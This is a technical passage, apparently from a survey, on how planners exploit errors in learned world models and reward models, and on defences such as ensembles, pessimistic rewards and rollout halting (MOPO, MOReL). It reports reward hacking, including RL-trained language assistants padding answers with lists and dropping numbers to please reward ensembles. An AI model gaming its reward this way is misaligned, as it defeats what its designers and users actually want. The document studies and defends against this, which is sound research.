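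The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, with a probability of 10%, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if random policies are allowed, a proxy can avoid every reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

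The theorem about world models has the same form. A model and an environment form an exploitable pair if they meet three conditions. The set of policies must contain an *open subset*, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The pair must be *non-trivial*, meaning that neither the model nor the environment makes all policies in the set equally good. It must also be *non-equivalent*, meaning that the model and the environment do not rank all the policies identically.

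The proof looks at small changes to a policy. Suppose that running one percentage point more often would add 1 point to the robot's real return, and so would using a two-handed grip one percentage point more often. The model correctly predicts that both changes help, but it predicts 1.01 points for running and 1 for the grip. If the robot then runs 1 percentage point more often and uses the grip 1.005 percentage points less often, its predicted return rises by 0.005 while its real return falls by 0.005. Such a combination exists wherever the best direction in which to change the policy differs between the model and the environment. If the best direction is the same in both throughout the open subset, the proof shows that both rank all policies identically, because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a ratio in a small region determine it everywhere.

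Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies. The theorem has limits, though, as the example with running and the grip shows. The reversal can be too small to matter, and the model's top-ranked policy may still be the best real one.

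### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Every reversal caused by a wrong model could also have come from a wrong reward. Suppose that steady walking is really better than running, but the model ranks running higher. A new reward can produce the same ranking in the real environment. For each action in each state, this reward is how often the running policy takes that action there minus how often the walking policy does, with later visits discounted. Running scores higher than walking under the new reward but lower under the true one, so the two rewards are hackable.

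This construction reproduces one reversal but may rank other policies differently from the world model, so it doesn't turn the model into an equivalent reward function. The opposite conversion, from a faulty reward to a faulty world model, can be impossible. Suppose the robot stands in front of two buttons that work in every state. The true reward is 1 for each press of the green button, and a faulty proxy gives 1 for each press of the red one, so the two rewards rank the buttons in opposite orders. No mistake about the next state could cause that reversal, because under the true reward a policy that always presses green earns 1 per step whatever state it reaches.

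The two problems also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list, some proxy differs from the true reward without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to their proof, excluding some unusual lists, and shows that world models have no such guarantee. It gives a task and three policies for which no suitable imperfect model exists, because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly. The example therefore rules out a general theorem but doesn't show that short lists are dangerous.

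### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable and mostly harmless, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal then counts only if the real environment prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case transition error of $\delta$, no such reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most

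$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 point, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A transition error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A horizon about 10 times longer therefore requires a model 100 times more accurate. For Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, the model could misplace at most about 1/110,000 of the probability at any step.

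To prove this, let $B$ be Lobel and Parr's bound for a model with correct rewards. A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so the reversal is impossible if $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the formula.

A planner can lose more than the tolerance. If a policy scores only 0.1 points higher in the model, the planner will still choose it, and the reversal doesn't count under the definition however bad the policy really is. Lobel and Parr's factor of two covers this case. At the safe horizon, the model's best policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best real one, so with a tolerance of 1 point, the planner loses at most 2 points.

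The formula also assumes that the model has the correct reward function, but agents in this field mostly learn one. The proof still works if we add back the reward error from Lobel and Parr's bound. With a transition error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, a reward predictor that can be wrong by 0.05 per step reduces the safe horizon from 11 steps to about 8.6. A termination predictor needs no separate treatment because the end of an episode counts as a state with no further reward, so failing to predict a fall that ends the episode is a transition error.

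Using the worst-case error is a more serious restriction. If the model is completely wrong about a single state and action, $\delta$ equals 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 shrinks to two steps, even if the robot never encounters that state and action. By Jiang's argument, a model that always predicts a slightly wrong camera image also has an error of 1. The theorems cover only finite numbers of states and actions, so they don't strictly apply to images or joint angles. Talvitie's hallucinated reward error avoids part of this problem by comparing rewards instead of states.

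The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in four small examples, each with three states and a horizon of 10 steps. In one exploitable pair, the model had a transition error of 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66 points, but the bound ruled out only reversals above 8.79 points. In another, the error was smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35 points. A third model had an error of 0.14 and produced no reversals. The harm an error does therefore depends heavily on where it occurs, which a single worst-case number can't capture.

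### Scoring a plan at its last step

An agent that replans may imagine $H$ steps but execute only the first $K$. If it scores each plan by the predicted distance from the goal at step $H$, its choice depends entirely on a state that it won't reach under that plan, and prediction errors have had the most steps to compound by then. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that a score based only on the final state doesn't require the actions or the states along the way to resemble the training data.

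*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML workshop, 2026) tested how much this choice of score matters for latent world models that learn from recordings and replan after executing part of each plan. Scoring plans at the last imagined step made some models look worse than they were. On Push-T and on TwoRoom, a navigation task, scoring the state at the end of the executed part restored the planner's performance. On a broader set of standard tasks, adding up the cost over all the steps restored most of it. The world model's predictions had been usable even when the planner failed, so a benchmark that reported only the original failures would have misled readers about the cause.

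Better timing was not enough on Far Door, a deceptive version of TwoRoom. Among planners that relied on a single predicted cost, including those with a value function, the best succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. Vesessook and Yang then gave the agent intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them, which raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. A simple method that retrieves the nearest recorded example also performed well, so part of that gain may come from staying close to the recordings.

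## What ensembles detect and what they miss

A planner can't check an imagined plan against a real outcome, but it can compare the predictions of an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same task. The models should agree when the recordings they were trained on contain enough information to determine the outcome, but their predictions often differ when the recordings don't. *Ensemble disagreement*, the spread among the predictions, can therefore indicate that a prediction rests on too little data, but it doesn't detect mistakes that all the models share.

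### Training several models and comparing them

A typical ensemble has about five networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the recordings in a different order. Some methods also give each network its own *bootstrap sample*, a dataset of the original size drawn at random from the recordings with replacement. Each sample repeats some recordings and omits about 37% of them.

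To roll out a plan, the system can use the ensemble's average prediction at every step, use one member for the whole rollout, or pick a member at random at every step. At each imagined state, it can also measure the spread of all the members' predictions.

How a planner uses the models' predictions affects how easily it can exploit the ensemble. Suppose a running plan scores 100 in two of the cup robot's five models and 20 in the other three, which predict a fall. Its average score is 52, so it beats steady walking at 50. If a randomly chosen model predicts each step instead, the two faulty models predict only about 40% of the steps, and one of the other three is likely to predict a fall early on. To score well, the plan then needs errors that most of the models share.

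### Missing data and real randomness

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more recordings would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as how far a foot slips on a wet floor. To separate them, each of the $N$ members predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the total variance is

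$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^2}_{\text{predicted randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

On a familiar wet floor, five models might all predict that the cup shifts sideways by 0 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The total variance is then 100 mm² from the spread within each model's prediction, plus 0 from differences between the models' means. On an unfamiliar carpet, each model might predict a standard deviation of only 1 mm, but with means of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 mm. The total variance is then 1 mm² from the spread within each prediction, plus 50 mm² from differences between the means. Training the models on recordings of the carpet would reduce the 50 mm².

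The same applies to episode endings. If every termination predictor in an ensemble outputs 50%, they agree that the episode is equally likely to end or continue. If half output 0% and half output 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the predictors.

Neither a network's predicted variance nor the disagreement between ensemble members reliably measures uncertainty far from the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) warns that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement depends on how the networks were trained as well as on what the data leave undetermined. In one of its examples, the data don't constrain some of a model's weights, so training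 leaves them at their random starting values. Doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance between members, even with the same data.

### Five predictions of one reward

Suppose the cup robot has five reward predictors. The table compares three ways to combine their outputs.

| State | Predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
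| Steady walking (familiar) | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Spinning with the cup (unfamiliar) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cup tilted away from the camera | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 |

The planner chooses walking under either of the cautious rules, but it chooses spinning under the mean because two high guesses outweigh two low ones. Many pessimistic rewards are also based on subtracting a multiple of the spread. However, a cautious planner would also reject spinning if spinning were safe and earned 1 per step.

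None of the rules helps with the tilted cup. The predictors agree closely, so the planner chooses that state whichever rule it uses.

### Disagreement about states, rewards and endings

An ensemble can reveal errors only in the quantities that its members predict separately. *SOMBRL* (2025), an exploration method, adds an ensemble to DreamerV3 to measure uncertainty about the next latent state, but not about the reward. In such an agent, the ensemble members can agree on the next latent state even when the reward predictor gives that state the wrong reward.

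Adding more reward predictors to an ensemble doesn't necessarily reveal an error they all share. Suppose a robot has thousands of videos of itself tilting cups but reward labels for only a few, and in every labeled video a level-looking rim came with a reward. Five next-state predictors correctly predict what a tilted cup will look like, so they barely disagree. Five reward predictors have all learned that a level-looking rim means reward, so they also agree, even when the cup is tilted and their prediction is wrong.

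Small disagreements about termination can have a large effect on predicted returns. Suppose five termination predictors put the fast gait's risk of a fall at 0%, 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and 1% per step. Their standard deviation is 0.0035, about a hundredth of the spread among the rewards for spinning. But the gait's expected return is only about half as large at a 1% risk as at 0%. A disagreement threshold that suits rewards would miss this, so it makes more sense to compare the returns that the ensemble members predict.

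### Early results in robot control

Two methods from 2018 made ensembles a standard defence against model exploitation. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for a simulated swimmer in a single learned model and found that its predicted return rose while its real return fell. Their method, ME-TRPO, instead trains the policy on rollouts in which a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts each step. Training continues while the policy keeps improving in at least 70% of the models, and then the agent collects more real data.

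ME-TRPO matched model-free methods on six simulated robots using about a hundredth as much real data. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on harder tasks such as the cheetah. Switching between members at every step was the most robust way to use their predictions. Using the mean or median prediction at each step did not prevent exploitation, and on the cheetah, performance fell later in training. Keeping one member for a whole episode also allowed the policy to exploit individual models.

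Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, plans actions instead of training a policy. It uses five networks trained on bootstrap samples, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. For every candidate plan, PETS simulates 20 futures spread across the networks and averages their rewards. On the cheetah task, it matched the performance of the model-free methods SAC and PPO with 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively.

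Chua and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. Ensembles that predicted variances did best on three of the four tasks, while a single network without variances did worst. Overall, a single network with variances ranked slightly above an ensemble without them, so predicting randomness contributed at least as much as having several models. How they simulated futures mattered less than which model they used.

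Neither method subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The experiments show that ensembles can limit the exploitation of predicted states, but they don't test learned rewards, because both methods use a known reward function.

### Which measures track real errors

Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not always show where the largest errors are. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several uncertainty measures with the true error in the predicted next state. In one test, they trained models on recordings from one policy and tested them on recordings from others. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed the imagined states and actions from those policies in the simulator.

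The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if higher uncertainty always goes with larger error and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Measure | Cheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
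| Largest randomness predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The best measure, the ensemble's standard deviation, is the square root of the total variance above, so it includes predicted randomness as well as disagreement among members. On the cheetah task, it became much less accurate for the policies that exploited the model, which is when accuracy matters most. Using more members didn't consistently help.

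Errors often spiked during a rollout rather than building up steadily. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher for a step with an error in the top 10% than for another step 90% of the time. It was worse at identifying states far from the recorded data, where the figure was 79%. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage because a model can be accurate on unfamiliar states, and a policy can learn from them.

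The models in this study also predicted rewards, but the correlations cover only errors in predicting the next state. Lu and colleagues suspect that poorly modelled sparse rewards limited their results on tasks with a robot hand.

Predicted randomness works almost as well as disagreement because these simulators are deterministic, so any variance that a well-trained network predicts reflects its own errors. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single model that predicts each part of the next state using the parts it has already predicted. This model outperformed ensembles on the same family of benchmarks. In an environment with real randomness, a single model's variance would mix that randomness with the model's errors.

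Results for latent world models are less encouraging. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) trained five versions of one model and compared their disagreement with errors in the predicted image features. The rank correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of the task's policy but only 0.03 for random actions. It fell when either the starting situation or the actions were less familiar. The predicted states also moved towards the training data and away from what really happened.

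Berger and colleagues saw similar drift in Dreamer's rollouts, and it could make ensemble disagreement useless for detecting errors. Once the models wrongly predict that a stumbling cheetah is running again, their predictions are likely to agree, because the data cover running well.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that 17 existing uncertainty measures barely changed, or changed in the wrong direction, when a rollout drifted or the environment changed. The paper proposes a competing measure, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), penalising disagreement slightly improved results on three planning tasks at some settings, but stronger penalties worsened them on two.

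### Why shared parts hide errors

Suppose each member's error is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is the same for all members and the $e_i$ are independent, average zero and have variance $v$. The expected squared error of the average prediction is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{N} .$$

Adding members shrinks $v/N$ but leaves $b^2$ unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$, so it contains no information about the shared error $b$. Members can share errors because they were trained on the same recordings or labels, have the same design, or take the same latent state as input.

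To save computation, many systems train several small output networks, or *heads*, on top of one large shared network. If the shared network gives an empty cup and a full cup the same latent state, each head will produce the same output for both, whatever its weights. Separate models might make different mistakes in encoding the cups, and their disagreement could then reveal the problem.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used five heads on one recurrent network to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In rollouts, disagreement among the heads grew with the prediction error. They took this as support for using disagreement to measure how far the predictions can be trusted.

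*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a released model and found that disagreement among its five heads greatly understated the error, even though the disagreement can rise at the right moments. Training fully separate models reduced the overconfidence by a factor of 2.03, but after 100 steps the errors were still 5.2 times as large as the disagreement implied. An interval that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time. If all members had equally large errors, a correlation of about 0.96 between those errors would produce this 5.2-fold gap.

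The factor of 2.03 may overstate the effect of the shared network, because the separate models were also trained on the data in different orders. The paper could correct the released model's intervals with a different multiplier for each rollout length, but the same kind of correction worked in only 17 of 36 cases on a model that had not been trained on the test episodes.

Larger networks may share a smaller part of their errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) splits an ensemble's error into a visible part, which appears as disagreement, and an invisible part, which includes shared errors. Disagreement fell by roughly 17–37% with ten times as many parameters, but the invisible part fell faster, so disagreement captured a larger share of the error in larger models. These results are for text prediction, where no planner was searching for the models' mistakes.

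### Ensembles of reward models for language

The most direct tests of reward ensembles under optimisation come from language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-standard setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with five proxy reward models. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same preferences, but with different random seeds. The paper compared the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

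When 25% of the preference labels were wrong, selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses with an ensemble gave a final gold reward about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Without wrong labels, the gain was about 30%. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance among its scores showed no overoptimisation in this test, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered performance.

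A variance penalty depends on the units of the reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Coste and colleagues preferred, the spinning robot scores 0.52 and the walking robot 0.50, so spinning still ranks higher. If every reward were 10 times larger, spinning would score −0.1 and walking 5.0. A penalty based on the standard deviation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the rewards.

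Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best.

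Ensembles were more useful when their members came from different pretraining runs. In a summarisation task, when a single reward model selected the summaries, a larger reward model rated them above the starting model's in 85.3% of cases. The figure rose to 87.3% with five reward models from one pretraining run and to 90% with five from different runs.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all ensemble members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, although people had not favoured lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The ensembles rewarded these changes, as their individual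 members did. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between Eisenstein and colleagues' results and those of Coste and colleagues. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the gold model both produced the preferences and judged the results, so its biases counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, and the one not trained on the preference data found more reward hacking. A judge trained on the same labels as the ensemble can share the ensemble's errors.

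*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three heads, which takes less compute than three full models, reached a similar gold reward. But *UMM-RM* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which ensembles with small trainable changes throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads. The first result doesn't show that heads make independent errors, since full models that start from the same pretrained network may share most of their errors too.

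### The missing test in world models

No one appears to have published a controlled test of whether an ensemble of reward predictors reduces reward hacking inside a learned world model. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for teams of agents, has several reward networks in one world model, but it blends the outputs of a selected few into one prediction and does not use their disagreement as a warning.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports the closest experiment in reinforcement learning, though it used a small environment and no world model. New policies trained from scratch on a single learned reward often did much worse than the policy originally trained alongside that reward. With an ensemble of five learned rewards, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The paper's explanation is that averaging reduces extreme rewards in unfamiliar states. This works only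 if the extremes differ between members.

A controlled test would keep the next-state predictor fixed and compare planners that use one reward predictor, five reward heads on the same latent state, or five reward predictors with separate encoders. Replaying the chosen plans in the real environment would then show which false rewards each ensemble had caught. Hallucinated states need a separate check because the predictors can agree on the wrong reward. For example, five reward predictors trained on real frames from Shooter might all output 0 for Talvitie's malformed explosion because it looks unlike any real one, even though the bullet had hit the target.

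## Pessimistic rewards and pessimistic endings

An estimate of the world model's error affects the planner's choice only if it enters the plan's score. A *pessimistic reward* is the predicted reward minus a penalty that grows with the estimated error. A *pessimistic ending* stops an imagined rollout once that error gets too high. Both ideas matter most in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new data from the real environment to correct the model's mistakes, such as failing to predict a fall.

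*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) works out how large the penalty has to be to give a guarantee. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) provides a similar analysis for ending rollouts early.

### The gap between imagined and real return

MOPO's derivation starts with an exact formula for how much a model overestimates a policy's return. Let $J$ be the policy's real return and $\hat J$ its return in the model, and assume for now that the model uses the real reward function, so only the transitions differ.

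Consider a series of hybrid worlds in which the model generates the first $j$ transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Let $W_j$ be the policy's return in such a world. Then $W_0 = J$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat J$ as $j$ grows. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single transition. Both reach the same states $s$ and actions $a$ after $j$ steps in the model. One then takes its next state $s'$ from the real environment and the other takes it from the model, and both continue in the real environment, where the rest of the episode is worth $V(s')$. The two returns therefore differ by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of

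$$G(s,a) = \mathbb E_{s'\sim\text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb E_{s'\sim\text{real}}[V(s')].$$

When we add up these differences, everything cancels except the two ends of the series. This gives the *telescoping lemma*:

$$\hat J - J = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The lemma also covers endings if we treat an ending as a transition to a terminal state worth 0. For example, the cup robot's fast gait has a 5% risk of a fall per step, but the termination predictor estimates 0.5%. Staying upright is really worth 16.8 points, so $G$ is 0.045 × 16.8 at every step. The imagined robot stays upright for 66.9 discounted steps. The lemma gives 0.99 × 0.045 × 16.8 × 66.9 = 50.1, which is the whole gap between the predicted and the real return.

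### From model error to a penalty

Nobody can compute $G$ directly, because it depends on the real value function. But $G$ can't be large if the model's transitions are nearly right, and there are two ways to make this precise.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, real values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states then changes the expected value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. (MOPO gives the corresponding constant for rewards that may also be negative, but that constant should be twice as large because the values then span twice the range.) Alternatively, if values change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, $G$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the predicted and real next states. Yu and colleagues prefer the first bound because they think $L$ generally can't be verified.

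Either way, $|G(s,a)| \le c\,d(s,a)$ for some constant $c$ and some measure $d$ of the model's error. Now suppose we have an estimate $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than $d(s,a)$, and set $\lambda = \gamma c$. Rearranging the lemma gives

$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[r - \gamma G\big] \;\ge\; \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[r - \lambda u\big].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the model under the pessimistic reward $r - \lambda u$. A planner that maximises it therefore maximises a lower bound on the real return.

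Yu and colleagues prove that the planner's policy scores at most $2\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[u]$ below any other policy, where $u$ is measured along the other policy's imagined rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers the other policy's score, and the model may already have underrated that policy by the same amount. For the policy that collected the data, $u$ should be small, so the planner's policy shouldn't be much worse than that one.

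The theory requires very large penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, $\lambda$ is 99. Even with a perfect error estimate of 0.045, the fast gait's reward drops from 1 to −3.46 per step, and its guaranteed return is −231. This lower bound is valid but very loose, since the gait's true return is 16.8. It is loose because the constant is set as if staying upright were worth 100 points. If we knew the true return and used it for $c$, the penalised return would be exactly 16.8. Steady walking, at 0.5 per step, would lose its entire reward if $u$ were about 0.005.

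Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) object in their review of such methods, *Offline Learning for Planning*, that a bound like this can be true but useless. If all real returns are positive but the penalty exceeds the reward everywhere, all penalised returns are negative, and the policy that maximises the bound may do no better than chance.

### What MOPO subtracts in practice

No known estimate $u$ provably bounds the error of a neural network. In practice, MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict held-out recordings best. Each predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward, and $u$ is the largest spread among the five. Imagined rollouts start from recorded states and mostly last one or five steps. The user chooses $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.5 to 5 in the main tests.

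Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this $u$ has no theoretical guarantee. On the cheetah task, Lu and colleagues found the same measure less reliable for policies that exploited the model. A spread in joint angles and speeds also fits the second version of the bound better than the first, although MOPO's theory doesn't use the second version.

A single $\lambda$ works especially poorly for endings. Suppose $u$ equals the true error in the fast gait's fall risk, 0.045. With $\lambda = 1$, the gait still scores 63.9, above steady walking's 50. Fully correcting its score requires $\lambda = 16.6$, because an error in the chance of survival must be multiplied by all the future reward the robot would lose in a fall. MOPO's networks don't predict termination probability, so an agent with a learned termination predictor needs a separate penalty for it.

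### The missing term for reward errors

The derivation so far assumes that the planner knows the reward function. If it uses a reward predictor $\hat r$ instead, the real return is

$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[\hat r - (\hat r - r) - \gamma G\big] \;\ge\; \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[\hat r - u_r - \lambda u\big],$$

where $u_r$ must be at least as large as the reward error $|\hat r - r|$. Without $u_r$, the guarantee fails. With perfect dynamics, for instance, $\lambda u$ can be zero everywhere, and nothing in the score counts against a false reward.

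Yu and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they suggest treating the reward as one more component of the next state, so that $u$ has to bound the error in both. This is sound in theory, and their networks do predict the reward along with the state. But a combined spread can hide uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a network predicts 17 numbers about the state and one reward, each with a spread of 0.5. The combined spread, the square root of the sum of squares, is 2.12 with the reward and 2.06 without it, so the reward's uncertainty barely changes the total.

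Angelotti and colleagues argue that a separate term for reward errors isn't really necessary, because they expect those errors in the same poorly sampled regions where the penalty already applies. That seems reasonable for cases like an unfamiliar spin with the cup, but it doesn't hold when the cup is tilted away from the camera. There, the model predicts the next frame well, so $u$ can be small even though the reward predictor is wrong by a full point per step.

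Impossible states, such as the hovering cup, have no true reward $r$, so the reward error is undefined for them. The telescoping lemma has a similar problem, because its hybrid worlds run the real environment from a state the model produced, and the real environment can't continue from a hovering cup.

We can repair the mathematics by assigning these impossible states any rewards and transitions we like, including the rewards the predictor outputs. This doesn't change $J$, because the real environment never visits them. But the step on which the model enters an impossible state then counts as a complete transition error, with a penalty of up to 99 points. MOPO's $u$ would have to be very large on exactly that step, and it won't be if all five networks confidently predict the same impossible state.

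### Stopping the rollout

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model is guaranteed to misplace at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the next-state probability. When a plan reaches an unknown pair, the model sends the agent to an added state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. In practice, MOReL compares the predictions of four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of them predict next states that are too far apart.

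If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\kappa$ is 1, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus a term for errors in the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the first term is 19.8, and returns can range from −100 to 100.

The agent's loss relative to the best real policy depends on when that policy would first take an unknown action. If that happens after 100 steps, stopping can lose up to 73 points. If it happens after 500 steps, the most it can lose is 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better, because the outcome can't be determined from the available data.

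The size of $\kappa$ matters when ordinary steps have negative rewards. Suppose again that the robot loses 1 point per step until it sets the cup on the table. If this takes 20 steps, it loses a discounted total of 18.2 points. If it takes an unknown action immediately, it loses 1 point and then $\kappa$ per step forever, for a discounted total of $1 + 99\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the planner goes to the nearest unknown action, just as it would for a falsely predicted ending. It chooses to deliver the cup only if $\kappa$ is above 0.174, or above 0.865 if the delivery takes 200 steps. A value of 1 is always enough, because HALT is then as bad as the worst real outcome.

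The code for MOReL's experiments ends the rollout instead of keeping the agent in HALT, and it gives a single final reward equal to the lowest recorded reward minus a constant between 30 and 200. With a constant of 50, the robot would get −51 for an unknown action and −86.6 for a 200-step delivery, so it would take the unknown action and end the rollout. The benchmark tasks gave positive rewards for moving forward, and in those tasks the exact value of this final reward hardly mattered as long as it wasn't positive.

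MOReL also assumes a known reward function. Its experiments calculate the reward from the predicted state with a formula, so they don't test a reward predictor.

### Hard stops and soft penalties

Suppose the robot has to step over a doorsill that appears in none of its recordings. A soft penalty might subtract 2 points for that step, after which the robot is back on familiar ground. With a hard stop, it would lose the chance to earn about 50 points beyond the door, so it never leaves the room. Yu and colleagues mention being able to take such a step and continue as a potential advantage of MOPO, which uses a soft penalty.

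But a soft penalty can also fail if later predicted rewards outweigh it. Suppose the uncertain step leads to the hovering cup, and all the models predict from then on that the cup stays level. The plan loses 2 points once and then collects 1 per step. A hard stop would prevent this if the detector flags the first step. The risk is realistic because Berger and colleagues saw Dreamer's rollouts drift towards familiar states.

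An agent trained with MOReL can take any number of steps just below the uncertainty threshold without penalty, whereas MOPO penalises each of them. Kidambi and colleagues also found that ending rollouts suddenly makes the policy harder to optimise.

### Early benchmark results

Both methods became known through D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the same method without a penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets. It did best on recordings from many stages of training and badly on some from a single mediocre policy. On one of those, from a two-legged walker, it scored 17.8, while a model-free method that stays close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL averaged 64.4 over the 12 datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6.

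Removing MOPO's penalty had very different effects depending on the task. On a mixed set of cheetah recordings, the average return stayed at about 6,400, but results varied much more between runs. In another test, the recordings showed a cheetah running, and the new task also rewarded jumping. The average return on that task was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it. Plain MBPO, which also has no penalty, had a return of 2,971, so other details of the setup mattered too. Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the estimated error with the true error, but this did not improve the return, which was 3,819.

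The penalty doesn't make a model reliable far from its data. Trained on recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, MOPO learned to run at a 30° angle with a higher return than the best recording. At 60°, its return was 841, less than half that of the best recording.

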